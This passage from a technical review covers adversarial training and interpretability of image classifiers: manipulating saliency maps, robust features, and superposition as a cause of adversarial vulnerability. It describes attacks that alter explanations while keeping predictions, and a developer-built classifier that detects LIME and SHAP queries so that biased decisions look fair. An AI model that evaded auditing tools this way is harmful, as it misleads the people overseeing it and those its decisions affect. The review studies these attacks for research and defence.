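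$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. The altered network's heatmaps were strongly distorted when computed from the scores but unchanged when computed from the probabilities.

Adversarial training does not remove this freedom. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding $g$ to a robust network's scores leaves its robust accuracy unchanged. The gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, avoids the problem because $g$ cancels out. However, Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient a great deal while hardly changing its value.

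This argument proves that predictions do not determine the saliency map, but it does not prove that ordinary maps are misleading, since nobody normally adds such a function. To explain why ordinary maps have any recognisable structure, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images in each class look like, with $e^{f_i(x)}$ proportional to the probability of image $x$ within class $i$. The gradient of a class's score then shows how to change the image to make it more typical of that class.

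To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. One was trained with score matching, which fits the implicit model to the real images, another was trained to make that fit worse, and a third was trained with a penalty on large gradients. They also generated images by following each network's gradients and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
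|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Score matching and the gradient penalty also gave clearer saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that adversarial training has a similar effect, and their idea is close to the manifold explanation.

They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks did best. Since those networks might just tolerate missing pixels better, the researchers repeated the test on the ordinary network, using each of the four networks' maps to choose the pixels. The two clearer maps were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying which pixels that network could do without.

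That result is a reason to doubt that a clear map explains one particular network. A map from another network contains no information about the ordinary network's peculiarities. It probably succeeded because it showed where the object was, and both networks depend on the object. An engineer looking for an unusual shortcut needs to know how this network differs from others, and a map of the object would not show that.

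### Testing the brightest pixels against the dimmest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared standard and robust networks directly. They asked whether the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the smallest:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
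2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and test it on images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

Retraining is necessary because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing. A random ranking gives a difference of about zero, and a negative difference means the dim pixels were more useful than the bright ones.

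For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. Simpler standard networks did no better than a random ranking at most values of $k$ on Fashion-MNIST, but they gave a positive difference on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Robust networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and larger perturbation budgets increased them. At $k = 10\%$ on SVHN, the robust networks' differences were roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network's.

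This is good evidence that adversarial training makes the gradient a better guide to which pixels are useful, but it does not prove that the original network used those pixels. The retrained network may rely on something the original did not use. It can also learn from the shape of the mask, since pixels that trace the outline of a dog reveal the label even if their colours do not.

### A dataset with a known answer

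Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image a network had to use. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same fixed pattern of lines for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the line pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both the digit and the line pattern, while those of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks highlighted only the digit.

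When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the top block. So in the original dataset, the gradients had also highlighted the empty block because digits appear there in other images. They call this feature leakage.

A smaller version of the task shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is the label, and the other nine are 0. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers and takes the sign is always right, but its gradient is the same at all five positions, so it doesn't show which one held the label. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide standard network with one hidden layer can end up with such a gradient, equally large at the five positions that can hold the label and zero at the others.

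When they trained a network on this task to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number, its gradient was large only at the position that held the label. They left open how adversarial training achieves this, but arithmetic suggests an answer for this small task. The classifier that adds the numbers fails because an attacker who shifts five numbers by 0.35 each changes their sum by 1.75, enough to turn +1 into −0.75. A classifier that ignores the first 0.35 of each number's size still works. After the attack, the label's number is at least 0.65 in size and the others are at most 0.35, so only the label's number affects the output. This classifier's gradient is zero wherever the original number is 0, so the leakage disappears.

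The standard network's gradient in BlockMNIST correctly shows that slightly changing the empty block would change the score. It is misleading only if someone takes it as the reason for the prediction. Adversarial training brings what the score is sensitive to closer to the reason for the prediction, by making the score insensitive to slight changes in empty regions.

A clear map from an adversarially trained network does not, however, explain a standard network already in use. Margeloiu and colleagues found that even two robust networks can give different maps of the same image. Each map could still be faithful to its own network.

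### Attacks that change only the map

An attacker may also leave the prediction alone and target the explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the perturbation that changes the map most while keeping the label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with the same predicted label}$$

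Here $\phi$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack reduces the importance of the brightest pixels, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third shifts brightness to a chosen region. In one example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the map's focus moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255. Even after random perturbations of this size, the original and new saliency maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 brightest pixels. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

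They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. After an attack on photographs of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images typically remained in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map almost freely. They minimised

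$$\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $x'$ the altered image. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output as it was. With one photograph, they produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, using 100 images for each. Every label stayed the same, and the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets.

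Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to curvature. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The attacker moves the image along this surface, so the score stays constant while the gradient turns. If the surface were a circle, a step of length 1 would turn the gradient by 0.6 degrees at a radius of 100 and by 57 degrees at a radius of 1.

ReLU units give the surface sharp corners, where the gradient can turn abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced them with softplus, which rounds off the corners to a degree set by a parameter β. They proved that the gradient's direction can then change by no more than a constant times β times the distance travelled along the surface, so a smaller β gives a more stable map. In their experiments, the replacement largely restored the original maps after an attack, and it made new attacks harder even when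 the attacker knew about it. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many gradient computations.

The smoothed map is computed from a rounded-off version of the network, but the original ReLU network still makes the prediction, so some of the map's stability comes from describing a slightly different network. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their attacks do not show saliency methods to be broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. It differs between them because the network is fragile, so a faithful map of that network has to be unstable too.

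The attacker can also be the person who built the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates such an attack on LIME and a similar method, SHAP. Both methods query the model on altered copies of an input, and these copies often look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can therefore build a classifier that detects the copies and gives harmless answers to them, so that its explanations look fair while it makes biased decisions about real people. *SHLIME* (2025), which tries to defend against this attack, reproduces results in which such classifiers fooled both methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Adversarial training doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker is the one who would have to carry it out.

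### Whether robust training protects the map

Training a network to withstand attacks on its predictions may do little to protect its saliency maps from attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tested this on MNIST by attacking the maps of a standard network and an adversarially trained one. They then measured what share of the brightest quarter of pixels stayed in the brightest quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for the standard network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, although the latter's maps looked much better. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 25%.

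Adversarial training penalises perturbations that raise the loss, but an attack can change the saliency map without raising the loss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest is usually almost perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest. This is consistent with Bhusal and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made maps more stable under random noise, because random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate search for perturbations that change the map.

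Levine and colleagues raised the overlap above 80% with adversarial training aimed at the maps themselves. But a stronger attack might lower that figure, so they also developed a method with a guarantee, Sparsified SmoothGrad. Like SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, but it first sets the brightest pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's final value $h$ is the share of copies in which it was among the brightest.

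Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker may change the image by an ℓ2 length of at most ρ. Pixel $a$ is certain to stay at least as bright as pixel $b$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(h_a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge h_b$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ρ is a tenth of σ, for example, a pixel that was among the brightest in 80% of copies cannot fall below one that was there in 73%. Comparing enough pairs of pixels gives a minimum overlap between the original map and any attacked one.

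The guarantee takes a lot of computation and covers only small changes to the image. The averages come from a limited number of copies, and with the usual 50 the margin of error is too large for a useful guarantee, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies for each map. Their ImageNet guarantees with different settings assume that ρ, the limit on the attacker's change, is 0.03. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one of the image's 150,528 values by less than 8 steps out of 255.

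A saliency map may be stable and still be wrong. For example, a method that always returned the same map would have an overlap of 100% under any attack.

### Whether robust networks see the same categories as people

A viewer who recognises a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network identifies birds much as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion without saliency maps. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make pictures that two of them confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". For each of 1,008 such pictures, ten of the study's 60 participants chose between the two labels.

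The four classifiers matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten participants agreed, the classifiers matched them only about half the time.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so each answer matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four had to be 50%. But a classifier with humanlike categories would still have scored much higher, between 85.5% and 87.9% in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues.

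They also tested 17 other robust classifiers, which the pictures had not been designed to fool. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is better evidence of a general difference between robust classifiers and people, because the pictures did not target the classifiers being tested. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people significantly more often.

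The study included no standard classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human categories. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. Adversarial training constrains a network around its training photographs, and the pictures in their own study were far from those.

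### Predicting a network's behaviour from its maps

A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the network will do or find its faults. Ordinary saliency maps have had mixed results on this test. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that the maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little to predict its output on new images.

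*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reports a larger benefit on unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Saliency maps improved people's predictions of the network's answers on these photographs about four times as much as example images did. However, the coefficients of the study's statistical model imply that, without example images, the maps made predictions worse for ordinary photographs that the network had classified correctly. The maps may have made people more suspicious of the network in general, rather than better at telling when it would fail.

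Neither study compared standard networks with robust ones. Very few studies seem to have made that comparison by asking people to predict a network's behaviour or find its faults. The evidence on how people use robust networks' maps consists mainly of ratings. Researchers could fill this gap by planting the same trojan in a standard network and a robust one, then asking people to identify the trigger from each network's maps.

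## Adversarial training and the features inside a network

Saliency maps leave out the layers between the pixels and the score. To explain those layers, researchers often label individual neurons. They collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and look for something the images have in common. If nearly all of them show a bird's head, the neuron appears to detect bird heads.

### Bird detectors without birds

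Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, used attacks to check such labels. They made ten altered versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, aiming each version at one of the ten classes that the networks considered least likely. The attack had to fool three networks at once, so that it would not depend on the quirks of one. For each neuron, they compared the real photographs that activated it most with the altered photographs that activated it most.

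One neuron in a late layer of VGG-16 responded to bird heads in real photographs. In adversarially altered photographs, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network now mistook for birds. It did not respond to birds that the attack had caused the network to misclassify. Other neurons showed the same pattern. The more specific the object a neuron seemed to detect, the more its response followed the attacker's target class rather than the contents of the picture. Dong and colleagues concluded that these neurons do not really detect objects.

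That conclusion may be too strong. The network computes its answer from these neurons, so an attack that produces the answer "bird" has to change some of the activations that support that answer. The experiment shows that the label "bird head" fails on attacked images, but the label could still describe well what the neuron does on ordinary ones.

To make the neurons more consistent, Dong and colleagues added a term to adversarial training. If $x^*$ is the altered version of image $x$, and $\phi$ the activations in the last convolutional layer, they minimised

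$$\alpha L(x, y) + (1-\alpha) L(x^*, y) + \beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2$$

The first two terms reward the correct label on both images. The last term penalises any difference between the activations the two images produce, because a network could learn to label both correctly without making its activations more stable.

Before this training, VGG-16's activations for an altered image were 26% farther from those for real images in its original class than the real images' activations typically were from one another. Afterwards, this difference disappeared. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 0.3% to 45.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. A slightly larger perturbation, FGSM at 5/255, still reduced the network's accuracy to 10.2%.

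In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) counted the neurons that matched a concept in Broden, a set of images with detailed labels for objects, textures and other visual concepts.

| Network | Objects, real images | Objects, attacked images | Textures, real images | Textures, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
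| AlexNet, adversarial | 16.4% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16, standard | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

On real images, adversarial training produced no additional object detectors in any of the three networks, although more neurons matched textures. This agrees with the earlier finding that neurons in robust networks mostly detect simple, low-level features. On attacked images, the training preserved many of VGG-16's object detectors but almost none of ResNet-18's. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.6 to 12.3 percentage points. The training used FGSM, a weak attack, so these results may understate the effects of PGD training.

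### Rebuilding an image from its activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a more striking difference with PGD training. They studied the last layer before the class scores, which in their ResNet50 describes each image with 2,048 numbers. Writing $R(x)$ for these numbers, they took two unrelated photographs and changed the first until its numbers matched those of the second:

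$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, the result still looked like the first photograph, although the network represented it almost exactly as it represented the second. A standard network can therefore represent two pictures almost identically even when they have nothing visible in common. With a robust network, the result looked like the second photograph, even when the starting point was random noise or when the second photograph showed a kind of object that was not in the training data.

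Matching the numbers in the robust network required changing the image by much more than the ℓ2 budget of 3 used in training, so the training had affected how the network represents images well outside that budget.

Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to make one of the 2,048 numbers as large as possible. This is a form of feature visualisation, which usually gives meaningless pictures unless researchers add assumptions about what natural images look like. Those assumptions make it hard to tell whether a recognisable shape comes from the network or from the method. With the robust network, recognisable patterns appeared without these assumptions. Maximising a given number produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs for which that number was largest. The researchers could add stripes to an animal and leave the rest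 of the photograph intact by stopping the process early.

These results seem to conflict with those of Salvatore and colleagues, who also started from random noise but mostly got more noise, even with robust networks. The difference may come from the methods. Salvatore and colleagues stopped once the network was confident of a class, which may require little visible structure. Engstrom and colleagues had to match all 2,048 numbers, which is a much stricter requirement, and they ran the search for 10,000 steps and used larger photographs.

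The clearer features came with lower accuracy, which fell from 76.1% to 57.9% on ImageNet and from 98.0% to 92.4% on the easier Restricted ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not count how many of the 2,048 numbers had a recognisable meaning.

### Describing one network's failures with another's features

An engineer who needs the accuracy of a standard network may still be able to use a robust network's features. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool called Barlow that uses them to describe the failures of another network:

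1. Collect all the images of one class, such as purses, and record which ones the network under inspection gets wrong.
2. Run the same images through a robust ResNet50 and record its features.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the first network fails.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict the failures from these features, and report the branches with high error rates.
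5. Show an engineer what each reported feature responds to.

In the last step, Barlow shows the images that activate the feature most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. In one case, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, which made the feature's meaning clearer.

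Singla and colleagues used Barlow to inspect a standard ResNet50 and found a feature that responds to buckles on purses. The network misclassified 41.8% of the purse images on which this feature was weak and, judging from their figures, about 21% of the rest. Barlow can also group images by the network's prediction. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 31.8% of the time if the collar feature was weak and about 16% of the time otherwise.

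These are correlations. Purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for another reason, and the standard network may not respond to buckles at all, since the feature belongs to the robust network. A copy/paste test would help settle this. If the standard network depends on buckles, pasting a buckle onto a purse it misclassifies should often correct the answer.

Barlow worked better when it inspected the robust network itself. For 97.7% of classes, it found a single-feature rule that met Singla and colleagues' thresholds, compared with 59.6% for the standard network. A network's own features are likely to describe its failures better than another network's do. The robust network may also have made more mistakes, leaving more for Barlow to find.

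People could describe most of the robust features. Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 visualisations to 312 crowd workers. For more than 800 of the visualisations, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint. Singla and colleagues also asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to examine the robust network's failures on two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. One practitioner noticed that a feature linked to seat belts looked like a hair detector. Neither study compared the robust features with a standard network's, and nobody tested whether the practitioners' proposed fixes worked.

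### More features than dimensions

The experiments so far do not show why adversarial training should make internal features clearer. One explanation starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's activations, usually a combination of many neurons. A layer with 20 neurons has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than 20 features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. The unwanted effect that one feature then has on another is called interference.

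Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction scaled to length 1. To read the strength of feature $j$, a later layer measures how far the activations $h$ extend in its direction:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Take a target feature that is absent from an image, and 50 other features that each overlap it by 0.1. If an ordinary photograph contains one of the 50 at a strength of 1, the target feature's reading is 0.1. The network can correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from the reading and treating negative results as zero. An attacker instead raises all 50 features by only 0.05 each:

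$$50 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

After the correction, 0.15 remains, and the network behaves as if the target feature were slightly present. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, except that the small changes add up across features instead of pixels. This would also explain why attacks look like noise, since the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

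Superposition works well on ordinary inputs if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most images. Few overlapping features then appear together, so the interference stays small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated this with a tiny network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden units and then tries to recover it:

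$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

When features are common, the network represents only as many as it has hidden units, but when they are rare it represents more, which causes some interference. As this superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, if superposition causes this vulnerability, making a model robust means giving up some features, which would explain why robust models are less accurate.

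### Casper's objections to the toy result

Casper, who worked on the feature-level attacks, objected that the experiment shows only a correlation, and that a network representing more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more to exploit. Casper also gave little importance to the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. In many networks, doubling the weights in a layer can quadruple this measure without changing any prediction.

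A commenter replied that this is not possible in the toy network, which uses the same weights to compress the features and to recover them, so doubling the weights would spoil the output. The commenter added that Elhage and colleagues also used a measure for individual features that does not depend on the scale of the weights, and it broadly agreed with the simpler one. Casper accepted the clarification. No one replied to a further concern that the way the weights were initialised might have affected the results.

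Casper considered another objection the most important. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of similar size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues (2022) had found the opposite. Another commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deep networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that a narrow layer must still hold more information per neuron. The answer depends on whether superposition is a property of one layer or of the whole network, and the toy experiment cannot settle this because its network has only one hidden layer.

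### Changing the overlap and the robustness

Gorton and Lewis addressed the concern about correlation by also intervening on robustness. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how rare the features were. An attacker could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 length. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, one feature makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU unit sets that reading to zero.

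Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given level of sparsity, the robust networks had fewer features per dimension than the non-robust ones. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Clean inputs activated few interfering features in either network, while adversarial inputs activated many only in the non-robust one.

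The number of features per dimension did not fully determine a network's vulnerability, since robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjectured that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how the arrangement determines the attack. In their task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore calculate the true class of any altered input, which nobody can do exactly for photographs. A linear network with encoder weights $W_e$ compresses the evidence into a few hidden units, then computes each class score from a direction $w$ in those units. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best way to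 raise the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is to change the input in proportion to

$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

If no directions overlap, this changes only the evidence for $s$ and $t$. Otherwise, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, by an amount that depends on how their directions line up with the difference between $w_t$ and $w_s$. The perturbations that PGD found were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with about 0 for random directions.

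When the network had as many hidden units as classes, it represented each class by a direction at right angles to the others. Stevinson and colleagues attacked this network 1,000 times without success, because any change large enough to alter its answer also altered the true class. In another test, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. This is a better answer to Casper's concern about correlation, because the attack depended on which directions overlapped, not just on how many directions there were.

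Results on the same task may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged the classes differently when the evidence for each class was independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### How far this holds for image classifiers

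Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as predicted from the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other CIFAR-10 classes was 0.89 with only two units in the narrow layer, but 0.16 with ten units, one for each class.

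A narrow layer may also form without anyone adding one. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The attacks still worked on the networks with ten units, where the classes barely overlapped in the final layer. Something else must have made these networks vulnerable, perhaps superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that their tests on image classifiers cover the overlap between classes in the final layer, not features recovered from earlier layers.

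To study those earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. An autoencoder limited to a fixed number of features at a time should make larger errors when more features overlap. The autoencoders consistently reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 features.

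Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason for this other than reduced superposition, but there is at least one plausible alternative. If a robust network ignores fine detail, its activations may vary in fewer ways from image to image. An autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted the autoencoder features that were active on clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, clean images activated an average of 126 features and images attacked with PGD activated 351. An increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but FGSM images activated only 128 on average. The PGD count may also be higher simply because PGD images produce activations that differ from those the autoencoders learned to reconstruct.

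### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They too trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, but they measured how evenly its features share the total activation. If $p_i$ is the share of feature $i$, the number of effective features is

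$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition, so four equally active features in two neurons give a level of 2. On toy networks for which Bereska and colleagues had reference values, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with them.

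They then trained networks of different sizes with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. How the number of effective features changed depended on how difficult the task was and how much capacity the network had. The number did not always fall, which suggests that robustness does not always require less superposition.

| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
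|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

When Bereska and colleagues reduced the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its normal width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. They suggested that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to discard some.

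This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in the same architecture. Their ResNet18s had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten, so they had much less spare capacity. But the two teams also used different measures. A layer can spread its activation over more features and still be easy to reconstruct, so the results may not conflict.

Bereska and colleagues' measure is better for comparing networks than for counting their features, because the result depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder. Some of their results also remain unexplained. For example, in three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training then reduced it.

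### Dropping the faint features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that when robustness reduces superposition, it does so because a robust network ignores non-robust features and therefore has fewer features to fit into the same space. In Gorton and Lewis's toy setup, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested. The features they dropped generally caused more interference than the ones they kept.

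To find out which features disappear, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 faint, with maximum values of 6.0 and 0.2. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features. Standard networks kept all 100 at the two highest levels, so the networks had room for the faint features and adversarial training removed them.

The design makes this outcome almost inevitable. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. At the highest sparsity tested, the budget is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a faint feature can have. Leaving out a faint feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. In photographs, non-robust features can be far more useful than these faint ones.

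Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which the effect appears. When features were much more common, both kinds of network dropped most of them, and when features were much rarer, both kept them all. The explanation fits Elimadi's robust version of GPT-2 Small, which also used fewer features than the standard version, but not the wide networks in which Bereska and colleagues found more features after adversarial training.

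Those wide networks also make it harder to explain the recognisable features of robust models by reduced superposition alone. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may replace shortcuts that mean nothing to people with a richer set of meaningful features. The number of features could then rise while each became easier to recognise. Another possibility is that robust models are easier to interpret only when their capacity is limited. Bereska and colleagues propose training one sparse autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, which would show whether robust training adds variants of existing features or replaces them with new ones.

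## Whether training for clear gradients makes a model robust

Adversarial training makes a network robust and, as a by-product, gives it clear gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that making a model interpretable might also make it hard to attack. If so, an engineer could get robustness by training for clear gradients on ordinary images, without computing an attack at every step.

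A rough calculation shows what such training would have to achieve. Let $m$ be the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. If the gradient of $m$ stays the same near the image, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of about

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_1}$$

With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, changing every value by 0.02 is enough to close the margin. With a norm of 10, it takes 0.2. Yet the two gradients can produce identical saliency maps, because software usually rescales a map before displaying it. The map then shows only the gradient's pattern, while the difficulty of an attack depends on the gradient's size and how steady it is from one point to the next. In all the experiments below, it is hard to tell whether a clear pattern improves robustness in any way other than by making the gradient smaller and steadier.

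### Penalising large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained for small gradients and expected clear ones to follow. They minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight update then requires the derivative of a derivative, which slightly more than doubled the training time. The idea goes back to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun introduced it as "double backpropagation". On small networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters, the penalty made the gradients visibly smoother, more so than FGSM training did.

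The robustness results were weaker than the paper's title suggests. The penalised networks did well on FGSM examples made for other networks, and when the perturbations were large they usually did better than FGSM-trained networks. But this is a weak test, because FGSM takes only one step and the examples were made for a different network. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the network's own gradients.

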